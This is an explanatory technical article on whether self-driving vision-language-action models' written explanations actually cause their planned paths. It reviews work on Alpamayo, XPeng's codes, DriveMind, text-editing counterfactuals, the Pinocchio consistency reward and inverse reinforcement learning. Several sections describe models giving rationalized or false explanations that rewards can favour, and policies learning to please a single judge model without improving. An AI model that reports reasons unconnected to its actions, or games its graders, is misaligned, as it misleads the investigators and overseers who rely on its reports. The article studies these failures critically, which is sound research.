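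The researchers also measured how far the car drove between incidents that were its own fault, which was 0.87 km with explanations and 0.86 km without them. In a separate comparison, replacing a slower, word-by-word method of generating the path with the action expert raised this distance from 0.59 to 1.27 km. So this change, which didn't involve reasons, had a much larger effect on the distance than the explanations did.

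Writing the explanations also takes time. On a workstation graphics card, the model took 99 milliseconds to produce a path, 70 of which it spent writing about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). NVIDIA also used the model to drive a test car on city streets and reports that it handled complex situations without human intervention, but the paper doesn't give the distance or number of trips.

### Rewarding good explanations

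The next stage of training uses reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces several combinations of text and path, and a program scores them. Training then makes combinations with above-average scores more likely. If four combinations score 5, 4, 2 and 1, the average is 3, so training favours the first two and discourages the others. Training also penalizes the model for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

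The score has three parts. The first is for the explanation, which a large reasoning model compares with the label in the dataset and gives between 0 and 5 points. The second is for consistency. A program converts the path into simple motions, such as slowing or steering left, and gives 1 point if they match the behaviour described in the text. It gives 0 if they don't match or if it can't identify a decision in the text. The third is for the path itself, with penalties for collisions, jerky movement and departing from the driver's path.

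The table shows how different combinations of rewards affected the smaller model. The path error here is for the most likely of six paths, so it is higher than the best-of-six errors above.

| Training | Path error (m) | Explanation score (0–5) | Text and path agree | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reward for explanation | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
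| Rewards for explanation and consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Safety reward added | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

When the researchers rewarded only the explanations, the model wrote better ones, but they agreed with its path less often. Adding the consistency reward restored much of the agreement and also reduced the path error. However, the model was trained on the same kinds of grading that produced these scores, so we should expect them to rise.

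Agreement between text and path is also a fairly weak requirement. Suppose the model slows at the crosswalk because of the bump but writes that it is yielding to the pedestrian. Its explanation matches the label, so it gets full marks for reasoning, and it also gets the consistency point because the path slows down as the text describes. If it wrote truthfully that it was slowing for the bump, it would still get the consistency point but would probably lose reasoning marks because its reason doesn't match the label, so the rewards in this case favour the false explanation.

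A policy that had learned to respond to the pedestrian would also get full marks. Telling the two policies apart requires changing the scene or the text. *VLADriveBench* (2026) changes the text by inserting different explanations into later Alpamayo models to see whether the driving changes.

### Inferring reasons from the car's motion

In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, the policy outputs two to six codes from a fixed vocabulary instead of sentences. For a right turn with a pedestrian nearby, the codes might stand for preparing to turn, slowing down and yielding to a hazard.

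To label a recording, a program uses the car's path to determine what the driver did. Several vision-language models generate possible reasons for the action, based on the scene and the driver's recorded motion. The program sorts these reasons into standard categories and uses the one with the most agreement as the label. The program labelled 3.1 million of the 3.6 million training samples in roughly this way, and people annotated 200,000 of the more complicated ones.

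Agreement between models shows that a reason is plausible, but it may not be the driver's reason. Nisbett and Wilson's readers and outsiders also agreed with each other, and were mostly wrong. Models trained on similar text could easily share a wrong assumption. At the crosswalk, they would probably all give the pedestrian as the reason, whichever driver they were shown.

XPeng's researchers compared their policy with three alternatives in open-loop tests. All errors are in metres over six seconds.

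| What the policy produces before its path | Average forward error | Average sideways error | Final sideways error in lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.65 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Explanation in sentences | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Compact codes that don't pair reasons with actions | 1.37 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| XPeng's codes | 1.32 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

XPeng's codes did best on every measure. But codes without XPeng's pairing of reasons and actions achieved about 84% of the reduction in forward error, and sentences achieved most of the improvement in lane changes. As with Alpamayo-R1, much of the benefit seems to come from giving the policy an intermediate description of what to do, and less from giving it the right reason.

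The main advantage of the codes is speed. XPeng estimates that an 80-token explanation takes 279 to 307 milliseconds, while six codes take 39 to 66. Its policy has to produce a new path every 83 milliseconds. But sentences may not always be too slow, since NVIDIA's model wrote about 40 tokens in 70 milliseconds on different hardware.

The codes also give a person less information. The code for yielding to a hazard covers both road users and obstacles, so a reader could not tell whether the policy had detected a pedestrian or a fallen branch. However, the policy can combine several codes, whereas NVIDIA's annotators must choose a single decision about speed.

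Learning to give reasons can interfere with driving. When XPeng's researchers trained the same part of the network to produce both codes and paths, the forward error over the first two seconds rose from 0.28 to 1.17 metres. With separate parts for the two tasks, it stayed at 0.28. XPeng has not reported closed-loop results, and it describes a reinforcement learning stage without evaluating it.

### Choosing the action before the reason

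The order in which a labelling model works can make its explanations look more consistent. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) have a large model choose the driving action first and then write a reason for it. Before training the policy, they reverse the order so that the reason comes first. This procedure prevents some contradictions in the data, but the policy learns to write a rationalization as if it were the reasoning that led to the action.

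In their method, a program marks an object as critical if it overlaps with the strip of road that the car went on to use. In the crosswalk example, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may be outside that strip, so the program could treat her as background even though the driver was slowing for her.

Yang and colleagues manually checked 195 scenes and found that 91.8% of the explanations in the labels were accurate. The finished policy chose the right action in 80.14% of 574 test samples, and its explanations were consistent with its actions 97.20% of the time. If both figures refer to the same samples, at least 17% of the answers combined a wrong action with an explanation consistent with it, and a consistency check would not have caught these errors.

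*NaviDriveVLM* (Tao, Taghavi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A large, general-purpose model describes the scene, recommends an action and explains it. A smaller model takes this text and the images as input and produces the path. Only the smaller model is trained on driving, so that training can't degrade the larger model's explanations.

In open-loop tests on nuScenes, this pair had an average error of 0.46 metres, compared with 0.60 for a larger single model. Tao and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations were correct, because they consider this subjective and difficult to quantify. They also gave the explaining model a command derived from the path the driver later took. This command can indicate that the car is slowing to a stop, so the model may only have to find a reason for an action already given in its input.

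Waymo and Wayve have also contributed to this research. *Alpamayo-R1* cites Waymo's EMMA as a language-based model that both interprets scenes and predicts paths. It also notes that Poutine, a model that writes out its reasoning, won Waymo's 2025 challenge for driving from camera images. Wayve's LingoQA is a widely used test of how well models answer questions about driving scenes, but it doesn't require them to drive.

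### Newer Alpamayo models

NVIDIA has since released several models in the same family. It describes Alpamayo 1 as a 10-billion-parameter research model that developers can use to train smaller ones. According to *ReasonBreak* (2026), Alpamayo 1 learned only by imitation, and version 1.5 added reinforcement learning.

Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and can use seven cameras covering the whole area around the car. NVIDIA reports a best-of-six path error of 0.911 metres on 1,434 difficult samples. We can't compare this directly with the 0.868 metres of the much smaller model in the 2025 paper, because the test sets are different. The rear-facing cameras could at least capture the lorry behind the driver, which the two forward-facing cameras in the earlier experiments could not.

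Alpamayo 2 Super can also write labels for new recordings. On 8,000 clips, its labels scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' labels, according to an automatically generated summary on NVIDIA's page. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports that NVIDIA has also released a labelling pipeline that needs no human annotation. If developers train their own policies on labels from either source, the reasons those policies learn will be another step removed from a driver's own reasons.

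NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes the Alpamayo models up to 2 Super as teachers that run in data centres, not in cars. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model for use in vehicles. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning in simulation improved the model's closed-loop driving by 48.9%, but both versions compared can produce explanations, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

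AlpaJudge, a separate model that NVIDIA has calibrated against human judgements, scores the explanations. Developers can use its scores to select training examples, reward the policy during training and evaluate the result. Using one judge for all three makes it easier for a policy to learn to get higher scores without its explanations becoming more accurate. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes two public competitions that the company runs, one testing closed-loop driving and the other testing reasoning in words. A model can therefore do well in either even if its reasons have no connection to its driving.

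Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time by generating an explanation only when it determines that one is necessary. On a quiet street, it may output a path and no text. Yang and colleagues' system similarly skips the explanation in scenes that a separate network classifies as simple. If that network misses the pedestrian at the kerb and classifies the scene as simple, the policy will generate no explanation for its next action, and an investigator will have only the recording and the policy to examine.

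## Testing whether a policy's stated reasons produce its actions

An investigator who has the policy can experiment on it as well as read its explanations. Suppose it slowed at a crosswalk and wrote that it was yielding to a pedestrian. She can rewrite that sentence, feed it back to the policy with the same images, and see whether the path changes. She can also erase the pedestrian from the images and let the policy produce new text and a new path. With enough computing power, she can train a second policy that never writes explanations and compare how the two drive.

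Only rewriting the policy's explanation isolates the effect of the text, because erasing a pedestrian from the scene also changes the images. Training a second policy without explanations shows whether good driving requires them. This is the weakest test of whether the first policy's explanations produce its actions, because the second policy may have found another way to produce the same path.

### Acting on the text and agreeing with it

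Foutter and colleagues call a policy mechanistically faithful if its text mediates its action, meaning that the observation affects the path only by affecting the text. Their own policy writes a scene description $z_1$, then a justification $z_2$, then a decision $z_3$ such as "yield, keep lane". In a mechanistically faithful policy, each step depends only on the one before it:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)\,p(a \mid z_3)$$

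If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", such a policy has to plan a right turn, even if the images had led it to keep its lane.

Requiring a policy to act only on its stated reasons is too strict for any usable policy. The words "turn right" don't contain the position of the kerb, so the policy has to look at the road again to plan the turn. A more realistic requirement is that the text determines which manoeuvre the car makes and the images determine how it makes it. But a policy that meets this requirement will drive toward a pedestrian visible in its camera images if it wrongly writes that the crosswalk is empty.

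Behavioural consistency is easier to check, because it only requires reading the output. A judge decides whether the description fits the image, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the decision and the justification. With $R(u,v)$ equal to 1 if a pair fits and 0 if it doesn't, the output counts as consistent only if all five pairs in the set $\mathcal{C}$ fit:

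$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} R(u,v)$$

This is a demanding score. If each check passes 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of outputs pass all five.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always passes the consistency test, given a perfect judge. They assume that each step makes sense in light of the previous one. A policy that sped up whenever it wrote "yield" would be acting on its text but would still fail. Except in such cases, consistency is necessary for faithfulness.

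Passing all five checks isn't sufficient to show that a policy's stated reasons produce its actions, though. The policy that slows for the bump but gives the pedestrian as its reason would pass them all, and it would also receive full scores from NVIDIA's rewards for explanation and consistency.

### Driving without images or explanations

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, approached the question through training. They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving recordings. Each sample has camera images and a text prompt that gives the car's speed, its positions and speeds over the last three seconds, and the next point on its route. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations. It was given the path the driver later took, but was instructed to write as if it were predicting that path.

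The researchers then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times, withholding different information each time. They tested the resulting models on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second plans, along with the ADE.

| Policy | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input, with explanations | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 |
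| Full input, no explanations | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 |
| No images, no explanations | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 |
| With explanations, no history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 |
| With explanations, no history or speed | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 |

The policy without images or explanations did as well as the one with both. This held even in scenarios where the car was waiting for a pedestrian to cross, where it scored 90.81 open-loop, compared with 90.14 for the policy with both. It could not detect the pedestrian, but its input included how the car had been moving. Removing speed and history hurt performance far more than removing the cameras, much as it did for the earlier planners that relied on ego status.

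Song and colleagues found the same pattern with a second model, LLaVA-1.6. Explanations seemed to help the first model only on collisions, where its rate was 2.15% with them and 2.55% without. This difference probably means little, because the second model collided more often with images and explanations (3.05%) than with neither (2.09%).

The scoring is coarse. A three-second plan counts as a miss only if some point on it is more than 6 metres from the driver's path, and the limit for average and final error is 8 metres. If the driver held her speed and the policy braked gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the car would be 4.5 metres short after three seconds and the plan would still pass. The path errors are more sensitive than the scores, but they also show no benefit from images or explanations.

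The short horizon is a more serious limit. A driver who notices a pedestrian further up the road may not react for the first few seconds, so a three-second plan can be right without taking the pedestrian into account. The closed-loop test doesn't help much with this. Song and colleagues describe it as non-reactive, which normally means that other road users repeat their recorded movements. In that case, a policy that drives much like the recorded driver will find the same gaps in traffic. The researchers also report closed-loop scores at horizons of one, two and three seconds, which suggests that the blind policy never had to drive for long.

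A car without cameras would not be expected to get across a town, so its high score partly reflects the benchmark, as Song and colleagues argue. Plans that are already nearly perfect without explanations leave little room for explanations to improve them, so these results don't show whether explanations would matter on a harder test.

### Replacing the text

Song and colleagues also intervened on the text of a single trained policy. They let the policy write its explanation, replaced the driving decision at the end with an incompatible one from another scene, and had the policy continue to the path. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. This small drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the text does not affect the path, because the score compares the path with the driver's and doesn't measure how far the replacement moved it. The score's tolerances are also so wide that a moderate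 change would not show up.

In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion in the prompt, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The planned path switched sides, but the explanation still justified the original manoeuvre. Inspecting one policy's outputs by hand, the researchers found this contradiction in every sample they tested. For that policy, the motion history rather than the explanation determined which way the car went.

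Rewarding a policy for better explanations barely reduced its sensitivity to a false speed in the prompt. The researchers rewarded the policy for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered in the scene, and it learned to mention most of them. They then added a false sideways speed, equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed, to the prompt. This moved the end of the planned path by 5.77 metres on average, compared with 5.89 metres for a policy trained without that reward. Some movement would be reasonable, since a car's velocity affects where it ends up, but both policies' planned paths moved about twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car.

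Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) directly measured how far editing a model's explanation moves its path, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. Each model wrote an explanation and produced a path. The researchers then edited the explanation, had the model produce a new path from the same images and random seed, and computed the ADE between the two paths.

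A model may react to any change of wording, including one that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, they also had the model drive from a paraphrase of its own explanation, and subtracted the effect:

$$\Delta_T = \mathrm{ADE}(a_T,\,a_{\text{self}}) - \mathrm{ADE}(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\,a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path from the original text and $a_T$ is the path from the edited text. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.5 metres and rewording that keeps the meaning moves it by 0.4 metres, the change of meaning accounts for only 0.1 metres.

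One edit deletes the content of the explanation, and another replaces it with the same length of dots. The other three change the decision by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a fixed template, or substituting a decision from another scene. In one example, a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk becomes a statement that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed. For a sense of scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras. All figures in the table are in metres.

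| Model and test set | Deleted | Dots | Rewritten | Negated | From another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
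| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Both seem to depend on having something where the explanation goes, but much less on its content. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the explanation made almost no difference, while all three changes of decision moved the path by about half a metre or more. The largest effect was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Rewriting the decision clearly affected Alpamayo-R1, but negating it had almost no effect, which is odd if the model was acting on the meaning.

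The percentage is hard to interpret. Blanking the cameras removes the road as well as everything on it, so we would expect it to have a much larger effect than changing a sentence. A better comparison would be with how far the path would move if it followed the new text, but Manalu and colleagues do not calculate this. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" would move the path a metre or two, while changing "stop" to "keep your speed" would move it much further. According to NVIDIA, the released Alpamayo-R1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead. In that time, a car at 30 km/h that keeps its speed travels about 36 metres further than one that brakes to a stop at 2 metres per second squared.

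Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decisions moved the end of its path by 2.09 metres on average. The model may have followed the new decision partway in most scenes, or completely in a few and not at all in the rest. The average doesn't show which, and the difference would matter to someone relying on the explanations.

### What changed between the two Alpamayo models

Reinforcement learning could explain why Alpamayo-1.5 responds more consistently to its text than Alpamayo-R1 does, since its training may have rewarded agreement between text and path. Manalu and colleagues treat the two models as a test of this because, they say, the models differ only in their later training. Their later training does differ, since NVIDIA released only the imitation-trained weights of Alpamayo-R1. The agreement scores that NVIDIA published for its consistency reward therefore do not describe the Alpamayo-R1 that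 outside researchers can download.

But the two models also differ in other ways. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) lists reinforcement learning alongside support for navigation guidance, user questions and varying numbers of cameras. Learning to answer questions or follow navigation instructions could also make a model more responsive to words. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* credits reinforcement learning with improving reasoning quality and alignment, among other things. That may be correct, but testing it would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with reinforcement learning.

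### Removing the object that the model cites

Manalu and colleagues also edited scenes by erasing the object named in a model's explanation as the reason for its action, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame. They discarded scenes where traces still revealed the object, such as the red glow of an erased car's taillight. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

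None of the new explanations cited the missing object as present or relevant, so the text depends on the images. But someone captioning the images would also stop mentioning a truck that was no longer there, so this result is not evidence about the driving.

The paths did not always fit the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's first explanation was that it was nudging right because a truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck gone, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right. The path stayed about the same, so the truck was evidently not needed for it. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but no rate, and they do not report how far the paths moved. It is therefore unclear how often the cited object affected the path.

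### Stated direction and actual direction

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check that requires no editing. They collected the scenes where a model wrote that it would move left or right, and looked at which side its path ended on. AutoVLA went the way it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes on one test set and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

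This is the most striking result in the paper, but the measure has a problem with bends. A car that stays in its lane on a left-hand bend also ends up to the left of where it was pointing. Over a distance $s$ on a bend of radius $R$, the sideways offset is roughly

$$y \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

A car's position at the end of a 6.4-second trajectory doesn't reliably show whether it made a stated nudge to one side. At 30 km/h, the car covers 53 metres in that time. Over that distance, a bend with a radius of 2.8 kilometres, which looks almost straight, moves the endpoint sideways by half a metre, enough to cancel a half-metre nudge in the other direction. If the car starts out pointing one degree away from the road's direction, the endpoint shifts by another 0.9 metres. Nudges are also temporary, so a car can move over for a parked truck as stated and return to the middle of its lane within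 six seconds, leaving no sign of the nudge in its endpoint.

In their instructions for labelling manoeuvres, Foutter and colleagues warn that a path shifts sideways on a curving road even when the car is only keeping its lane, so a large sideways offset alone isn't evidence of a manoeuvre.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the two groups' median endpoints. For Alpamayo-1.5, the medians after "left" and "right" were only 0.01 metres apart. Left and right bends should roughly cancel out in a median, so half-metre nudges that lasted to the end of the path would leave a gap of about a metre. But if bends scatter the endpoints by around 5 metres, chance alone can shift the gap by about a metre in groups of this size. The result is therefore compatible with a model that ignores its stated direction and with one that makes small nudges as stated.

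AutoVLA's medians were 7.06 metres apart on the first test set, so its statements there probably concerned turns and lane changes, which a slight bend can't hide. The driving instruction in AutoVLA's input could also explain its high agreement, since an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. The text edits support this explanation, because swapping in a decision from another scene moved AutoVLA's path by only about a centimetre on that test set. AutoVLA appears to be a real example of a model whose text and path agree even though the path hardly depends on what the text describes.

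The researchers could use their existing paths to separate nudges from bends in the road. When an edit changes "left" to "right", the paths before and after the edit come from the same scene, so subtracting one from the other removes the bend. The difference would show whether the car moved toward the newly stated side. The paper reports how far each edit moved the path, but not in which direction.

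### Rewarding consistency

If a policy's text and path often disagree, a developer can try to remove the disagreement through training. Foutter and colleagues first checked whether ordinary reinforcement learning already does this. For 200 samples, an annotator compared an Alpamayo model's explanations from before and after reinforcement learning, judging whether they differed and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was more accurate.

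The paths often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the new explanation was better, so there was some link between the two, but the researchers describe it as weak and inconclusive. The samples were split into six categories, so most comparisons use a few dozen scenes or fewer. The evaluation also involved no intervention, so it can't show whether either model used its explanations.

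Their remedy is Pinocchio, a separate model that checks the five pairs described above. They assembled 40,000 outputs to train it. Some were ordinary annotations or a planner's own attempts, and in others they had introduced a mismatch, such as by swapping the justifications of two scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each pair as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 outputs, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

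During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward is higher when its path is close to the driver's and when Pinocchio gives its pairs a high probability of being consistent. The consistency reward adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, so a single bad pair lowers it sharply. Five pairs at 0.8 each give −1.1, while four at 0.95 and one at 0.05 give −3.2. A good description of the scene therefore can't make up for a path that contradicts the planner's justification.

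The researchers trained their planners on American roads and tested them on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany. The table compares planners that started from the same imitation-trained model.

| Reward | ADE (m) | Path fits justification (%) | All five pairs fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.117 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Path accuracy | 4.169 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
| Similarity to reference explanation and driving | 4.282 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
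| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.324 | 71.1 | 61.4 |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% in faithfulness are percentage-point differences in the last column, against the third and second rows respectively. On American roads, the lead over the third row was smaller, at 2.4 points. Pinocchio's planner gave up some accuracy for consistency, with a path error about 4% higher than that of the planner rewarded only for accuracy, and nearly two fifths of its outputs still failed at least one check. Gemini both supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from and graded these results, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini accepts.

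In a further comparison, the planner received a higher reward if its path was more probable given its own text than when that text was replaced with text written for a different manoeuvre. This directly rewards dependence on the text, but 43.9% of outputs passed all five checks, hardly more than with a reward for path accuracy alone. The reward may still have increased dependence, because the checks measure only consistency. Text edits like those of Manalu and colleagues would measure dependence, but Foutter and colleagues do not report such edits on any of the finished planners.

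Gemini edited 66 images to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a fallen cyclist, and then judged whether each planner's text and path responded to it. Pinocchio's planner responded correctly and consistently in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, or about five scenes against three. The claim that Pinocchio's planner responds 1.6 times as well to rare counterfactual scenes is based on this small difference. None of the planners had seen generated images in training, which may partly explain why they all did badly.

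The separate scores for text and path are more informative. The path of Pinocchio's planner responded clearly to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its text identified the hazard and stated a suitable response in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path responded properly without a proper explanation. Even in a planner trained for consistency, the images seem to influence the path in ways that bypass the text.

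### Why the results differ

Song and colleagues found that changing the text had almost no effect, while Manalu and colleagues found a modest effect in Alpamayo-1.5. Part of the difference comes from the measurements. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decisions shifted the end of its path by an average of two metres. The swapped-decision test could have missed an effect of that size, because a two-metre shift would often not change a score with tolerances of 6 to 8 metres.

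The policies also differ. Song and colleagues' models received the car's recent positions as numbers in the prompt and wrote their path as numbers too, so continuing the series was an easy way to reduce the loss. In both cases, the labeler had seen what the driver did next, so the stated decision is a useful hint about the path. The car's current motion is nearly as good a hint over three seconds but a poorer one over the six seconds or so that Alpamayo plans, where using the text should therefore do more to reduce the loss.

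The DriveMind experiments are good evidence that a policy can write sensible explanations while planning from its speed and history rather than from those explanations. They don't establish that every vision-language-action model does so. In the released models, the text edits show that the stated decision can influence the path somewhat, most clearly in Alpamayo-1.5. Pinocchio shows that training can make text and path agree more often, which would help an engineer spot contradictions but doesn't establish whether the text produces the path. None of the three papers tests the newer Alpamayo 2 Super.

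Every text edit that changes the meaning also changes the decision, so these edits can't show whether the reason has a separate effect. At the crosswalk, an investigator could keep the decision to slow down and change only the reason, from the pedestrian to the speed bump. A policy that acts on its stated reason should plan to stop before the crossing for the pedestrian and to roll slowly over the speed bump. If it plans the same path for both reasons, it may be responding only to the word "slow".

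## Inferring an expert's goals from behaviour

Researchers can also try to infer a driver's reasons without asking anyone to explain them. They record what she does and work out which goals her driving would serve. If she gives up a few seconds at every crosswalk where someone is waiting, she apparently values something there more than the time.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the main technical version of this idea. It infers a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car that has to merge into a congested freeway. Recordings of earlier drivers on similar ramps could show how a typical driver weighs safety against speed.

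A reward would explain more than a copied action, because it also implies what the driver would do in other situations. However, several rewards can fit the same driving.

### Fitting a reward

Suppose $\tau$ is a path the car could take. A simple reward is a weighted sum of features of that path, such as how long it takes, how hard the car brakes, and how close it comes to a pedestrian:

$$r(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(\tau)$$

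The features $f_i$ can be computed from the recording, and the weights $w_i$ are unknown. Drivers aren't perfectly consistent, so the method also has to allow for variation. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp r(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp r(\tau')}$$

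The sum runs over all the paths the driver could have taken. Each additional unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. As *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) explains, later researchers extended the method to continuous motion and used it to predict human driving, including the styles of individual drivers.

A program fits the weights in a loop:

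1. It starts with a guess, for example zero for every weight.
2. It calculates how likely each path would be under those weights, and from this the average value of each feature.
3. It compares these averages with the driver's.
4. It raises the weight of any feature that the driver's paths have more of than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any feature they have less of.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the averages match.

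The fourth step follows from the formula. For a recorded path $\tau^*$, the slope of the log-probability with respect to a weight is the driver's value of the feature minus the model's average:

$$\frac{\partial \log P(\tau^*)}{\partial w_i} = f_i(\tau^*) - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, f_i(\tau)$$

The second step takes the most computation because a car can follow infinitely many paths. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) estimates the sum from a sample of paths that a real vehicle could follow, and reports better results than three other IRL algorithms on recorded traffic.

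### Two rewards for one driver

At the crosswalk, suppose the driver has two options, to slow down or to keep her speed. Slowing always costs 0.5, where a cost is a negative reward. Under a "pedestrian reward", keeping speed past a waiting pedestrian costs 3. Under a "bump reward", keeping speed over the bump costs 3. When the pedestrian and the bump are both there, the two rewards give the same prediction:

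$$P(\text{slow}) = \frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5} + e^{-3}} \approx 0.92$$

At the next crosswalk, someone is waiting but there is no bump. The pedestrian reward still predicts slowing with probability 0.92. Under the bump reward, keeping speed now costs nothing, so the prediction falls to

$$P(\text{slow}) = \frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5} + e^{0}} \approx 0.38$$

The last column of the table adds a third reward, which splits the penalty into 1.5 for the pedestrian and 1.5 for the bump.

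| Scene | Pedestrian reward | Bump reward | Split reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and bump | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Bump only | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

If every recording has both a pedestrian and a bump, the fitting loop ends at the split reward. With both penalties at zero, the model predicts that the driver will keep her speed 62% of the time, but she does so only 8% of the time. The program therefore raises both penalties, always by the same amount because the two features occur in exactly the same recordings. The resulting reward describes a driver who cares a little about each feature, which is wrong for this driver because she doesn't care about bumps. The even split comes entirely from starting both penalties at zero.

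More recordings of the same crosswalk wouldn't help, since all three rewards fit them equally well. A few recordings with a pedestrian but no bump would help, for the same reason they would correct a policy trained by behaviour cloning. IRL changes what the learner looks for, but it still depends on the driver having been in situations where the possible causes occur separately.

The figure is as high as 0.38, even with nothing to slow down for at the crosswalk, because the formula gives options of similar cost nearly equal probabilities. Multiplying every cost by four would lower it to 0.12 and push the 0.92 close to 1. The overall scale of the costs therefore reflects how reliably the driver picks the lower-cost option. The method assumes that she tends to pick it.

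### What behaviour leaves open

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out the basic ambiguity in 2000, in one of the first papers on IRL. If the reward is zero for everything, all behaviour is equally good, so any driver is optimal. They suggested preferring rewards under which the expert's choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Maximum-entropy IRL rules out the zero reward in the crosswalk example, because under that reward the driver would be predicted to slow only half the time, but other ambiguities remain, as the table shows.

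Later, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterised more precisely which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data of several kinds, including expert demonstrations. Which rewards remain depends on how the researcher assumes that goals lead to behaviour. In the framework of *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a learner can't distinguish two rewards if both would produce the same behaviour under that assumption.

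In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour in one environment doesn't determine the reward. But for experts who choose with some randomness, as in the maximum-entropy model, they prove that the reward can be recovered up to a constant if the same expert acts in sufficiently different environments. The crosswalk without a bump is a small example of a different environment. The reward can also be recovered if the expert acts under two different discount factors, which set how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

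Ambiguity about the reward doesn't always matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. In a town with a bump at every crosswalk where people wait, a car trained on any of the three rewards would slow in the right places. The choice of reward wouldn't matter to a passenger there, but it would matter to someone who wanted to explain the car's driving or use the car in another town.

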